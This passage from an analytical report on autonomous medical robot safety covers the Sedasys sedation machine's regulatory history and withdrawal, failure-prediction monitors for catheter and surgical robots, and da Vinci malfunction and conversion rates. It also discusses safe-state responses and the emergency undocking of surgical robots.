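Some of Sedasys's advantage in oxygen scores may have come from the extra oxygen it supplied. Patients stopped breathing about equally often in both groups, so the machine probably did not prevent many pauses in breathing. It did raise the oxygen supply automatically as soon as the oxygen reading fell below 96%, while the comparison group was guaranteed only 2 litres a minute. Higher oxygen levels are still a real benefit to patients, but a cheap device that did not control the propofol might provide much of that benefit.

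One centre also had a large effect on the results. It treated about 18% of the colonoscopy patients in the comparison group but accounted for about 70% of that group's total oxygen score. The FDA repeated the analysis without this centre and another with high scores, and the advantage in colonoscopy remained. It also checked whether heavy dosing in the comparison group explained the result, since a fifth of those colonoscopy patients had received more midazolam than the label recommends in a single dose. Excluding them did not change the conclusion.

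### Rejection and appeal

The advisory panel voted 8 to 2 for approval with conditions, although it worried about oversedation, the small number of centres and measuring an oxygen score instead of harm to patients. But the FDA's device centre rejected the application. Ethicon appealed, and the FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011), a notice of a planned hearing, gives both sides' positions.

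The device centre was mainly concerned about the depth of sedation. Five Sedasys patients had entered general anaesthesia, compared with one in the comparison group, and the centre called such episodes a "serious safety signal". Ethicon replied that the episodes were brief and that none of the five patients had stopped breathing or run low on oxygen. There were too few episodes to determine whether Sedasys caused more of them, though propofol sedation is well known for deepening into unconsciousness.

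The device centre also objected that nobody had tested whether Ethicon's training course would prepare staff to handle an oversedated patient. Ethicon answered that the trial had tested this, since the doctors in it had received training beforehand. That answer is weak, because too few patients became oversedated for the trial to show much about how well staff would cope.

The two sides also disagreed about what Sedasys should be compared with. Ethicon had compared it with the sedation it would replace, but the device centre wanted a comparison with propofol given by people trained in general anaesthesia. According to *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company complained that the FDA had never suggested this before the rejection. Ethicon's comparison shows whether patients who would otherwise get midazolam are better off with the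 machine, but not whether patients who would otherwise have an anaesthetist are worse off. The savings were supposed to come from this second group.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists told the FDA that there was too little safety data and that the machine could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness (Becker's Hospital Review, *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*). Sibert, an anaesthetist in Los Angeles, asked who in the room could manage the patient's airway once the machine had stopped the drug. She said extra oxygen can hide a blocked airway because it keeps the oxygen reading from the patient's finger normal for longer. She also expected busy clinics to accept unsuitable patients and to hesitate to stop and call for help.

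Sibert's question about the airway was a good one, even though anaesthetists stood to lose income from Sedasys, because turning off the pump does not open a blocked throat. The risk is greater in gastroscopy, where the endoscope takes up much of the throat, and the trial's gastroscopy patients ran low on oxygen more often than its colonoscopy patients.

Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara raised a different problem in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation* (2014): endoscopy often requires deep sedation. Randy Hickle, the anaesthetist who first had the idea for Sedasys, said in *Sedasys launches computer-assisted personalized sedation system* (Becker's ASC Review, 2014) that the machine was designed to give lighter sedation than anaesthetists usually give with propofol. That made it safer, but it was unclear whether patients would be comfortable enough.

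### Approval with an anaesthetist in the building

The FDA had scheduled the hearing for December 2011. The two sides reached an agreement at about that time, according to FDAnews' *J&J's Persistence With Sedasys Pays Off With Approvable Letter*, and the FDA granted full approval on 3 May 2013.

The approval rested on the same 2007 trial as the rejection, but the backup arrangements had changed. An independent society of anaesthetic specialists had developed a training course with five simulated emergencies, and Ethicon had accepted that an anaesthesia professional must be on site whenever the machine was in use. The FDA said it did not yet know whether the course could replace an anaesthetist's hands-on experience.

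The other conditions limited Sedasys to adults who were healthy or had mild disease, were having a colonoscopy or gastroscopy, and needed no more than moderate sedation. The person watching the patient and managing the sedation could have no part in the procedure. The panel had also wanted an age limit of 70, but the FDA dropped it and relied on the patient's general health.

Ethicon also had to run two further studies, which could have ended the requirement for an anaesthetist on site. One would follow 866 patients to check whether staff responded to every alarm, and a single confirmed failure to respond would keep the requirement. The other would follow 7,430 patients and count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue a patient's airway by hand. Two rescues, or one caused by poor training, would also keep the requirement. If the true rate were one rescue per 1,000 patients, the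 chance of fewer than two rescues in a study of that size would be only about 0.5%, so passing would have been strong evidence that the true rate was lower.

Sedasys therefore still needed a specialist, though no longer in the room. The FDA accepted this only for light sedation in fairly healthy people, with somebody at the bedside who could open an airway. Keyhole gallbladder removal, with the patient unconscious and on a ventilator, meets none of these conditions except perhaps the patient's health. The approval is a poor precedent for removing the anaesthetist from an operation, though its staged trials and its limit on rescues could be useful models for a surgical robot.

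### A year of routine use in Seattle

Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle was the first US hospital to use Sedasys routinely. Lin and colleagues, five of whom had consulted for the manufacturer, reported on 2,677 colonoscopies there between September 2014 and August 2015. A gastroenterologist, a specially trained nurse and a technician were in the room, and an anaesthesia professional was in the building.

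Oxygen levels fell mildly in 20 patients, and staff lifted the chin and reduced or paused the propofol. Two others had a sharper fall and needed less than a minute of breathing support through a mask. In one of these cases the doctor called an anaesthetist, but the patient recovered before the anaesthetist had to intervene. Nobody needed an emergency breathing tube or suffered permanent injury from the sedation.

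Those two cases are the best answer to Sibert's question, and they show that the people in the room had the skills, at least in a hospital with experienced staff and carefully chosen patients. The results also weaken the objection about light sedation, because only four patients were markedly agitated or uncomfortable and doctors completed 98.8% of the colonoscopies. Gastroscopy was harder, and Lin and colleagues left it for a separate paper.

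Low blood pressure occurred in 21 patients, none of whom had symptoms, and staff treated it by reducing the propofol. The designers had decided not to automate this response. Its use by staff doesn't prove them wrong, because staff could first rule out other causes.

The study has no complication figures for the hospital's earlier patients on midazolam, so it can't show that Sedasys was safer. About 1.4% of the Sedasys patients had more serious disease than the machine's approval allowed, although the hospital chose them deliberately and excluded anyone with chronic lung disease or heart failure.

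### The recall and the withdrawal

In May 2015, Ethicon warned customers that the control unit's plastic was deteriorating because hospitals had disinfected it using methods not listed in the instructions. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, a copy of FDA data, lists this recall as Class 1, the most serious category. The company told hospitals to display the notice, inform their staff and report any concerns about the machine's condition. The alarms and dose limits did not protect against this hazard, which came from the people who cleaned the machine between patients. A safety case for a surgical robot would also have to cover the people who clean it.

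There is no sign that the recall led to the withdrawal ten months later. Ethicon said only that it wanted to concentrate on "high growth and strategic portfolio opportunities", as quoted in Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. A month earlier, Johnson & Johnson had announced about 3,000 job cuts in its medical device business. Ethicon denied that safety was a factor, according to AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys*, and Andrew Ross, head of gastroenterology at Virginia Mason, said the company had told the hospital the decision was purely economic.

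Sedasys had sold poorly, largely because of how US insurers paid for endoscopy. It cost $150 to $200 per patient, while an anaesthesia professional cost $600 to $2,000. But the anaesthesia professional billed the insurer separately, whereas the clinic had to cover the machine's supplies from its own fixed payment. If Sedasys replaced a $600 anaesthesia professional, the insurer saved $600 and the clinic lost up to $200, on top of the up to $200,000 it had spent on the machine. Loma Linda University Medical Center in California first used Sedasys for every eligible colonoscopy patient, then limited it to those who were hard to sedate. Virginia Mason, however, saved over $14,000 a month in recovery-room overtime because its patients woke sooner.

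The anaesthetist requirement made the economics worse, because a clinic without an anaesthetist on site could not use the machine. William Landess, a nurse anaesthetist in South Carolina, told AORN that some clinics had wanted Sedasys to replace an anaesthesia provider, which he called dangerous. He also suspected that fear of lawsuits put buyers off.

Mahmoud and Mason (2018) also blame the design in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*. Sedasys could only reduce the dose, it provided no more than moderate sedation, and its dosing schedule was too slow for short procedures. The average procedure in the preliminary studies took less than seven minutes, but the loading dose took three minutes, and some patients had fentanyl three minutes before that. The features that made Sedasys safe enough to approve also made it harder to sell, although safety did not directly cause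 the withdrawal.

In late 2016, Virginia Mason switched to ordinary nurse-controlled infusion pumps, with the same dosing and safety rules. Lin and colleagues reported excellent early experience in more than 200 cases. If this holds in more cases, much of the safety in Seattle may have come from the low doses, the choice of patients and the trained nurse, and less from the machine.

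## A catheter robot that predicts its own failures

Sedasys paused its drug only after a patient's oxygen or breathing had changed. A run-time monitor is more useful if it warns earlier, while there is still time to choose a response. Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, built such a monitor for a robot that steers a catheter through the veins of the head. In simulation, it flagged nearly every failure about three seconds ahead. In a physical model, it also gave frequent warnings during runs that succeeded.

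The robot pushes and turns a guidewire and a catheter to reach the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein along the top of the brain. In early trials, doctors have implanted electrodes there by hand so that people with severe paralysis can control a device with their brain signals. The team split the route into two stages. The neck stage runs from the jugular vein past several junctions to the lower end of the sinus, and the sinus stage continues to the top of the head. Steering software for each stage learned by trial and error, entirely in simulation.

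### From wire movement to a risk score

A tracking program finds three points near the tip of the guidewire. The steering software receives the current and previous positions of those points, the position of the target and its own last command. It doesn't receive the X-ray picture or a map of the veins.

The failure predictor is a separate neural network that runs alongside. It receives the same numbers, along with the change in each since the last step and a measure of how far the attempt has progressed. It also keeps a summary of earlier steps, so it can detect patterns that develop over time, such as a wire that is pushed repeatedly without advancing.

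To train the predictor, the team ran the finished steering software many times in simulation. They labelled the last 20 steps before each failure as 1 and every other step as 0. The predictor therefore estimates the probability that the run will fail within the next 20 steps, which take a little under three seconds.

When the score reaches 0.50, the system shows the operator a warning. If the score stays above 0.80 for six steps in a row, the system pulls the guidewire back at full speed for ten steps. The six-step rule filters out brief spikes but uses up almost a second of the warning time. At the simulator's full speed, ten steps would withdraw about 5 centimetres of wire, though the physical robot moved more slowly.

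### Results in simulated and printed veins

The team trained the software on one model of the veins and kept a second, with different anatomy, for testing. They then printed both in rigid plastic and ran the robot in them under a hospital X-ray machine.

| Veins and stage | Simulated runs that succeeded | Simulated failures flagged | Good simulated runs flagged | Physical runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
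| Familiar, neck | 214 of 250 | 36 of 36 | 5 of 214 | 4 of 5 |
| Familiar, sinus | 246 of 250 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 246 | 4 of 5 |
| Unfamiliar, neck | 105 of 250 | 144 of 145 | 7 of 105 | 2 of 5 |
| Unfamiliar, sinus | 229 of 250 | 21 of 21 | 2 of 229 | 4 of 5 |

In simulation, the predictor caught 99.3% to 100% of failures, typically 22 to 27 steps ahead. It still performed well in the unfamiliar veins, even though the steering software failed in more than half of the neck runs there.

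Elapsed time alone could give nearly the same results if the predictor's progress measure shows how much of the allowed time has passed. A simulated run had 450 steps, or about 60 seconds, to reach the target, while successful runs took only 10 to 13 seconds on average, so a run still unfinished after 57 seconds will almost always fail. The warnings also cluster just over 20 steps before failure, as they would if the predictor relied on elapsed time. Robertshaw and colleagues report no test of the predictor without the progress measure.

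In the physical model, 14 of 20 runs succeeded. One wire went into the wrong jugular vein and five got stuck. The risk score rose before these failures, but it also rose during successful runs. In the neck stage, the average score for successful runs was above the warning threshold for much of the later part of the run. In the sinus stage, it climbed to between 0.40 and 0.60.

### What changed between the test beds

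A learned predictor is reliable only while its inputs resemble its training data. Engineers call a drift away from that data a covariate shift. Robertshaw and colleagues suspect such a shift in the wire's movement, the timing or the coordinates taken from the X-ray images.

The physical robot's slower speed alone could explain much of it. The wire moved less between steps, much as a stuck wire does in the simulator. Successful physical runs also took 85 to 188 seconds on average, far longer than any simulated run could last. If the predictor relies on elapsed time, a slow success would look like a run about to fail. The neck stage in the familiar veins had the longest successful runs, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

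The team recommends recalibrating the predictor on physical data. It would probably need recalibrating again for living veins, which are softer than printed plastic and have blood flowing through them. A safety case therefore couldn't use the simulator's 99% figure for patients.

The predictor was also trained on a narrow definition of failure. A run succeeded if the wire reached the target. Nobody measured the force on the vein wall or looked for tears, so a run that damaged the vein would still have counted as a success. Because the predictor and the steering software use the same three tracked points, a tracking error could also cause errors in both at once.

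### No comparison without the withdrawal

The team switched on automatic withdrawal for physical runs in the unfamiliar veins, and six of ten succeeded. They did no matching runs with it switched off, so it may have helped some of the six succeed, contributed to some of the four failures, or only added time.

Withdrawal also makes false alarms harder to count. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that an alarm isn't false merely because the response to it prevented the failure. Without comparison runs, nobody can tell whether withdrawing prevented a failure or was unnecessary.

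Robertshaw and colleagues propose comparing an operator alone, an operator with warnings, and automatic withdrawal. This would take many more runs, about 120 per group for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 85% success.

### A monitor trained only on successes

The catheter predictor learned from failures, so it may miss kinds of failure that the simulator never produced. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, avoided this problem by training a monitor only on successful demonstrations. The monitor uses recent camera images and the commands sent to the robot to score how far the latest image departs from what normally follows.

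The team recorded 19 successful runs of each task and set the alarm threshold at the highest score among them. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. This guarantee no longer holds if conditions change, as they did for the catheter.

The team tested the monitor on four tasks, two in simulation and two on a research version of the da Vinci robot with artificial tissue. With a camera near the instrument's tip, it detected 306 of 320 failures (95.6%) and wrongly flagged 2 of 80 successful runs. With a fixed camera, it detected only 46% of failures. The lower figure may be more relevant to keyhole surgery, where the endoscope is often the only camera.

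On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. That is soon enough to respond to a dropped needle, but probably too late to stop scissors from closing on the wrong duct. The monitor, like SRT-H's self-correction, therefore can't replace a check before each cut.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of runs fail, and a monitor catches 99% of failures but wrongly flags 5% of good runs. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 fail and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 good runs. Of the 594 alarms, 99 (one in six) are real.

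If a fraction *p* of runs fail, and the monitor catches a fraction *d* of failures and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of good runs, then the share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table gives this share for a monitor that catches 99% of failures.

| Runs that fail | 5% of good runs flagged | 1% flagged | 0.1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
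| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

About 93% of the alarms in the catheter simulations were correct, mostly because a fifth of the runs failed. If the steering improved and the monitor stayed the same, fewer runs would fail and a larger share of the alarms would be false. A surgical robot good enough to use on patients would therefore need a far lower false-alarm rate than a prototype does.

Long operations make this harder. If each of SRT-H's 17 tasks had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, 35% of flawless operations would have at least one false alarm.

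Whether the false alarms matter depends on the response. When one alarm in six is real, responding is worthwhile if it prevents more than five times as much harm in a real emergency as it causes in a false alarm. A ten-second pause before the first clip is easily worthwhile, but opening the abdomen might not be. A sensible system would start with low-risk responses, such as pausing to take another picture, and use drastic ones only when the evidence is stronger. Staff would also learn to ignore the alarms if too many were false.

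### Choosing a safe state

Detecting a failure helps only if the response works. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a monitor for a robot that packs reels. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13, or 72% of all failures. In surgery, the wrong response can also injure the patient.

Gao and colleagues describe three kinds of stop in the standard for industrial machinery: cutting the power at once, slowing to a stop under control and then cutting the power, and slowing to a stop under control with the power left on. Emergency stops normally have to cut the power, but a surgical robot without power might let go of an artery. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of safeguards for robots, warns that stopping, calling a person and switching to a backup controller are safe only under certain conditions.

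| Response | Half-cut artery | Clamped kidney artery | Catheter in a brain vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and cut the power | Dangerous if an instrument is controlling the bleeding | Safe for a while if the clamp stays shut without power | Tension in the wire may still move the tip |
| Withdraw | May remove the pressure that controls the bleeding | Opening the clamp can cause heavy bleeding | Can free a stuck wire or unplug a hole |
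| Hold still, power on | Works if clips or pressure control the bleeding | Works for a limited time | Usually the best first response |
| Finish the step | Best if the clips hold and it is the right vessel | Best if the robot can still close the wound in time | Dangerous if the wire has met resistance |

A partly cut artery can bleed for longer than one cut right through because it can't pull back. According to NSW Health's *Peripheral Vascular Injury*, a cleanly severed artery often pulls back and tightens, which limits the bleeding. According to an old review printed under *Book Reviews*, the surgeon Guthrie advised cutting a small artery through completely and tying a larger one above and below the wound.

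A monitor that reports only "failure likely" can't distinguish between failures that need different responses. SRT-H places its clips before it cuts, so an artery half-cut between secure clips shouldn't bleed, and finishing the cut is reasonable. If a clip has slipped, *Biliary Complications Postlaparoscopic Cholecystectomy* recommends pressing on the bleeding point with forceps for several minutes and placing clips only once the source is visible. If the robot may be cutting the main bile duct, it should stop, because finishing would turn a partial injury into a complete one.

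A clamped artery is a safe state only for a limited time. When surgeons remove a kidney tumour, they often clamp the kidney's artery to keep the wound from bleeding. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of warm ischemia time on short-term renal function*, pooled ten studies with 4,993 patients and concluded that more than 25 to 30 minutes without blood can damage the kidney. The limit is uncertain because estimates from the individual studies ranged from 10 to 45 minutes. *Surgical Determinants of Outcomes in Partial Nephrectomy* adds that the amount of kidney the surgeon preserves usually matters more than small differences in clamping time.

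A robot could therefore hold still, but it would have to track how long the clamp had been on. If it failed after 12 minutes and a surgeon took another 18 minutes to start work (the average delay in the hip-replacement reports), the kidney would have gone 30 minutes without blood.

Withdrawing a device from a brain vessel can be the worst choice. Doctors perforate a vessel in 0.9% to 4.9% of patients when they remove a clot, according to *What You Always Wanted to Know about Endovascular Therapy*. They should then leave the device in place, because it may partly plug the hole. These figures come from arteries, while the catheter robot works in veins. But *Efficiency of Embolization Microcoils for the Repair of Brachiocephalic Vein Perforation*, a case report about a large chest vein, also calls pulling a catheter straight out after such an injury very dangerous.

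Even holding still takes some care. *pEGASUS HPC stent pusher-assisted catheterization (PAC) of nonruptured cerebral aneurysms* describes a case in which tension in a set of nested catheters suddenly released and drove the innermost one through the wall of an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. The catheter had to come out, but it was blocking the hole it had made, so the doctors laid a metal coil across the hole while they carefully drew the catheter back. The patient had a headache and went home after eight days.

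Robertshaw's robot would pull the wire back whether it was stuck in a side branch or had gone through the vessel wall. Pulling back is a reasonable way to free a stuck wire, but the predictor has no force sensor or view of the vessel, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Holding still and alerting a doctor would be a better default until it has one or the other.

### Three layers of authority in RoboAssist

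The catheter system withdraws the wire for a fixed ten steps, whether or not the problem has gone away. A different survey with the same short title, *Physical AI* (2026), argues that a robot should return to normal operation only when there is evidence that the cause is resolved.

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAssist*, built a stricter rule into a humanoid robot that fetches and hands over supplies in simulated operations. It has three layers of protection, each with more authority than the one before:

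- A navigation layer slows the robot as it nears a protected area around the surgeon and stops it at the boundary.
- A handover layer uses an AI model that interprets camera images. If the surgeon moves unexpectedly or gets too close, it interrupts the handover and moves the robot away. The handover can resume once the model classifies the situation as safe.
- A supervisor checks for abnormal force, excessive joint speed and persistent shaking. It can override both other layers and stop the robot.

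The supervisor's stop is latched, meaning it stays on after the abnormal reading has gone. Only an explicit recovery signal from outside can release it, and only once the fault has cleared. This keeps the robot from repeatedly starting and stopping when a reading hovers around its limit.

The force check responded in 20 milliseconds, while the camera-based check took 4.8 seconds. An arm moving at 10 centimetres a second would travel 2 millimetres before the force check responded and 48 centimetres before the camera-based check did. In five tests with a hazard in the cameras' blind zone, the robot took protective action twice without the supervisor and all five times with it. Five tests are very few, but they support having a fast, simple check that doesn't depend on the cameras.

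A surgical robot would need a different kind of latch. RoboAssist's robot can usually stop while holding a tray, but a surgical robot may be pressing on an artery when it has to stop. The surgical robot's highest layer should therefore block new cuts but keep the power on and maintain any grip that controls bleeding. The recovery signal would have to come from someone able to judge whether the operation can continue. If a kidney artery were clamped, that person would have less than half an hour to decide.

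## Robot breakdowns and the handover to a human team

Whoever judges whether a stopped robot can continue may also have to finish the operation by hand. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from robots that surgeons control from a console, because hospitals have used them in millions of operations. With the established da Vinci robots, technical faults cause teams to switch to non-robotic surgery or abandon the operation in roughly 2 to 12 of every 10,000 cases. Newer robots malfunction more often, so autonomous robots might too, since they would also be new.

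### What breaks

A 2026 legal review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still relies on a study of the years 2000 to 2013 for its most comprehensive data. That study, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016), used software to search MAUDE, the FDA's public database of medical device problems. It found 10,624 reports about surgical robots, including 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths, over a period when surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the United States. In an earlier version of the paper, Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015) sorted the malfunctions by type.

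| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Conversions | Postponed operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 38 | 5 |
| Electrical arcing, sparks or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 18 | 0 |
| Instruments moved without a command or did not respond | 1,078 | 52 | 93 | 21 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 330 | 133 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 145 | 94 |

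One report can appear in several rows. About 5,000 more reports described other faults, mostly broken parts.

System errors and video faults made up only 7% of all reports but led to 59% of the conversions. Arcing and broken pieces injured more patients but rarely forced surgeons to stop using the robot. Computer or camera faults would therefore cause most of a standby team's technical calls.

Instrument faults need a different safeguard. When a piece of an instrument breaks off today, the surgeon or the assistant notices, and the team searches for it. An autonomous robot would have to detect the missing piece before continuing. Unintended movements would also be harder to catch. A surgeon at the console knows when an instrument has moved without a command, but an autonomous robot has nobody at the controls, so a separate monitor would have to check each movement against the robot's commands.

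The reports have serious limits. Hospital staff and patients voluntarily submitted only about 2% of them, and manufacturers and distributors submitted the rest. Many problems go unreported, so Alemzadeh and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. A report also does not establish that the robot caused the harm. Reporting habits change too. The yearly rate rose from about 550 reports per 100,000 operations to about 1,000 in 2013, after the manufacturer changed its reporting practices and the press took an interest, while the rate of injuries and deaths stayed about the same.

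The undercount may be large. The database implies about 4.5 conversions per 10,000 operations. In the hospital studies that Alemzadeh and colleagues summarise, surgeons converted because of a fault in an average of 90 per 10,000, 20 times as many. Some of that gap probably exists because hospitals with an unreliable robot had more reason to publish.

### How often the robot cannot finish

Three newer analyses cover far more operations. *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) covers 66,651 reports in the same FDA database, from January 2015 to June 2025. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pools 25 published studies. *AUA 2025* (Pham, 2025) summarises a conference talk in which Paciotti presented the manufacturer's own records for 2022.

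| Data on da Vinci robots | Operations | Conversions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA reports, 2015 to mid-2025 | 15.9 million | 2.2 |
| Pooled studies, up to November 2024 | 3.3 million | 9 |
| Manufacturer's records, 2022 | 1.8 million | 5 |

In the manufacturer's records, teams abandoned another 7 operations in 10,000. These figures are all low, and they agree more closely than one might expect from such different methods. In the pooled studies, the rate of injuries from malfunctions was about 1 in 10,000.

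A hospital should also plan its staffing for alerts that don't lead to conversion. At least one system alert occurred in 2.45% of the operations in the manufacturer's records. Even if every converted or abandoned operation had an alert, teams resolved about 95% of the alerts and carried on with the robot. Somebody had to restart a system, reseat an instrument or decide that a message was harmless. Without a surgeon or an experienced assistant in the room, calls for human help could be about 20 times as frequent as converted and abandoned operations combined.

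The da Vinci figures also reflect more than two decades of refinement. *Comparative outcomes of Hugo RAS and Versius surgical systems versus da Vinci* (Thayalan, Toubasey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of two newer competitors. In one study, the Hugo robot malfunctioned in 14% of prostate operations and the da Vinci in 0.5%. In another, with 50 patients per robot, researchers counted 4 malfunctions with the da Vinci, 20 with Hugo and 38 with Versius, and a single malfunction could take up to 16 minutes. A third competitor, Senhance, malfunctioned in 3.4% of 295 hysterectomies, according to *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies*.

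Most of these malfunctions did not end the robotic operation. *The Hugo™ RAS system in gynecologic robotic surgery* reports six conversions (1.35% of patients), two of them caused by a faulty console. Those two cases give a rate of about 45 technical conversions per 10,000 patients, five times the pooled da Vinci rate, but they are too few for a reliable estimate.

New designs from an established manufacturer can have the same trouble. Hsieh and Huang found that reports of conversion were 9.4 times as frequent with the single-port da Vinci SP as with the standard models. Surgeons may use the SP for different patients and operations, so its design may not be the only cause.

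Problems in the patient, such as bleeding, scar tissue or anatomy that the surgeon cannot make out, cause more conversions than machine faults do. Even a robot that never broke down would therefore need a fallback. About 1% of robotic operations end in conversion for any reason. For gallbladder removal, *Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Mukadam, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives rates of conversion to open surgery of under 1% with a robot and 2% to 3% with ordinary keyhole surgery.

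A low conversion rate isn't always a good sign, since a surgeon who persists too long with a difficult gallbladder also converts less often. In one analysis of US Medicare patients, surgeons seriously injured the bile duct in 0.72% of robotic operations and 0.23% of keyhole ones. In later studies from experienced robotic surgeons, the rate was 0.1% or less, so the robot itself may not be the cause. Still, a safety case that counted conversions as failures would make a robot look safer if it didn't call for human help.

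### When to give up on the robot

Rules for conversion are easier to follow if the team agrees on them before the operation. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) reports operations on two pigs with remotely controlled humanoid robots. The team's rule was to stop using the robot and convert if the pig's circulation became unstable, the surgeon could no longer see or reach well enough to continue safely, or the robot's technical limits prevented a safe finish.

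The team never had to convert, but the robot needed a lot of help. It had to pivot each instrument around the port in the pig's abdominal wall, and it calculated the port's position from camera images. As the pig breathed and the robot's base slipped, the true position drifted from the calculated one. The team paused with the instruments held still and recalibrated or moved the robot when the drift became large, the view deteriorated or an instrument behaved unexpectedly.

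| | First pig | Second pig |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the surgeon actively controlling the robot | 56 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Times the team positioned or recalibrated the robot | 8 | 4 |
| Pauses of more than three minutes | 2 | 3 |
| Pauses of less than one minute | 7 | 4 |

The robot also overheated at times. Liang and colleagues write that repositioning typically took at least three minutes, yet they count fewer long pauses than repositionings, so the total time lost is unclear. In the second pig, some bile spilled and the liver bled slightly, and the team dealt with both using suction and an electric cutting instrument.

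People also did more of the surgery than "no conversions" suggests. The robot had no clip applier it could hold, so the team moved one robot arm aside and closed the duct and artery with ordinary keyhole instruments. This was planned, so it did not count as a conversion. Liang and colleagues report that a second robot helped only briefly, in the first operation, and that a human assistant did most of the bedside work in both, although UC San Diego describes the second operation as the work of two robots side by side.

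The three conditions worked because an experienced surgeon was there to interpret them. An autonomous robot would need measurable versions, such as a blood pressure below a set limit, a minute without a clear view of the duct, or a third recalibration. The limit on recalibrations may be the most useful. Each pause in these operations was harmless, but a robot that keeps recovering from small faults can add an hour to the patient's time under anaesthetic without meeting any other condition for conversion.

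### Five minutes of bleeding

When someone decides to convert, the robot's arms are still attached to the ports, its instruments may be gripping tissue, and its cart stands where the surgeon needs to be. Detaching the robot is called undocking.

Suppose an autonomous robot tears an artery and the patient loses 200 millilitres of blood a minute. The table gives an illustrative timetable for a well-rehearsed team with a standby surgeon nearby.

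| Minute | Step | Blood lost by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise: the anaesthetist or a monitor detects the bleeding and halts the robot | 200 ml |
| 2 | Call: someone declares the emergency, and the standby surgeon comes in | 400 ml |
| 3 | Undock: staff remove the instruments, detach the arms and move the cart | 600 ml |
| 4 | Gain access: the surgeon opens the abdomen | 800 ml |
| 5 | Control: the surgeon presses on the artery, packs the wound and clamps the vessel | 1,000 ml |

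A litre is about a fifth of an adult's blood. If the standby surgeon were in another building and took five minutes longer to arrive, the patient would lose about two-fifths of it.

In *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (2026), Ryan, Shakir and Francis asked 52 people who work with surgical robots what each member of the operating team should do when the robot must be detached from the patient in an emergency. After four rounds of questions, 37 statements had reached the required 80% agreement. Only 28 of the 52 worked in a unit with a formal protocol for undocking.

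The procedure begins with a spoken declaration, which the team repeats back. *When seconds matter* (Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital where only the console surgeon or the anaesthetist may say "emergency undock". Ryan's panel also agreed that bedside staff should not pull out instruments until the console surgeon tells them to. Without a console surgeon, the hospital would have to decide beforehand who can declare the emergency and order the instruments removed. The anaesthetist may be a poor choice because an emergency is when they are busiest.

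Next, staff straighten the instruments, release them from the tissue and take them out before detaching the arms. If the robot has lost power, they can open an instrument's jaws with a hexagonal key, according to *Standardising robotic system setup*.

If an instrument is pressing on the bleeding artery, the team should leave that arm in place until something else controls the bleeding. All 40 panellists who voted on this agreed. Several said this usually means waiting until the surgeon has opened the abdomen. On robots with all their arms on one cart, the cart may not move while any arm is attached, so the surgeon may have to open the abdomen with the robot still over the patient. That is awkward, but an instrument that holds firm could prevent most of the litre of blood loss given in the table.

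Drills give good measurements of undocking time. Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026), in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, ran 18 drills in Dresden in which a manikin's heart stopped under a robot. Undocking took an average of 21 seconds with a da Vinci and 41 seconds with a Hugo. Staff at the same hospital had taken 4.0 and 5.6 minutes in ordinary operations. The hospital that Büdeyri and colleagues describe cut its emergency undocking time from three minutes to 40 seconds through practice. For a patient losing 200 millilitres of blood a minute, the faster undocking would save almost half a litre.

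There is much less evidence for the last two minutes in the table. The Dresden teams had to start chest compressions, so their results don't cover opening an abdomen and finding an artery. Ryan's panel agreed unanimously that a trained bedside assistant may open and pack the abdomen before the surgeon is ready, and 90% agreed that the surgeon may skip the full hand scrub when seconds matter. Nobody has tested these recommendations as a whole. The panel did not vote on the order of the steps, and it included no scrub or circulating nurses, who would have to move the cart.

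Removing the surgeon also creates a delay that none of these drills measured. Today, the surgeon who converts to open surgery has usually been watching the operation on the console. A standby surgeon would arrive without knowing which tube the robot has clipped, what it has cut or where the blood is coming from. The robot could keep a short summary on the screen, with the last clear picture of the artery, but the surgeon would still need time to take it in.

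### How many standby teams

A standby team is appealing because a few surgeons could cover many rooms. Suppose a hospital has 20 rooms with autonomous robots, each operation takes two hours, and 1% of operations need the team for an hour. The 1% is close to the present rate of conversion for all causes. The rooms would complete ten operations an hour, so the team would be called once every ten hours on average.

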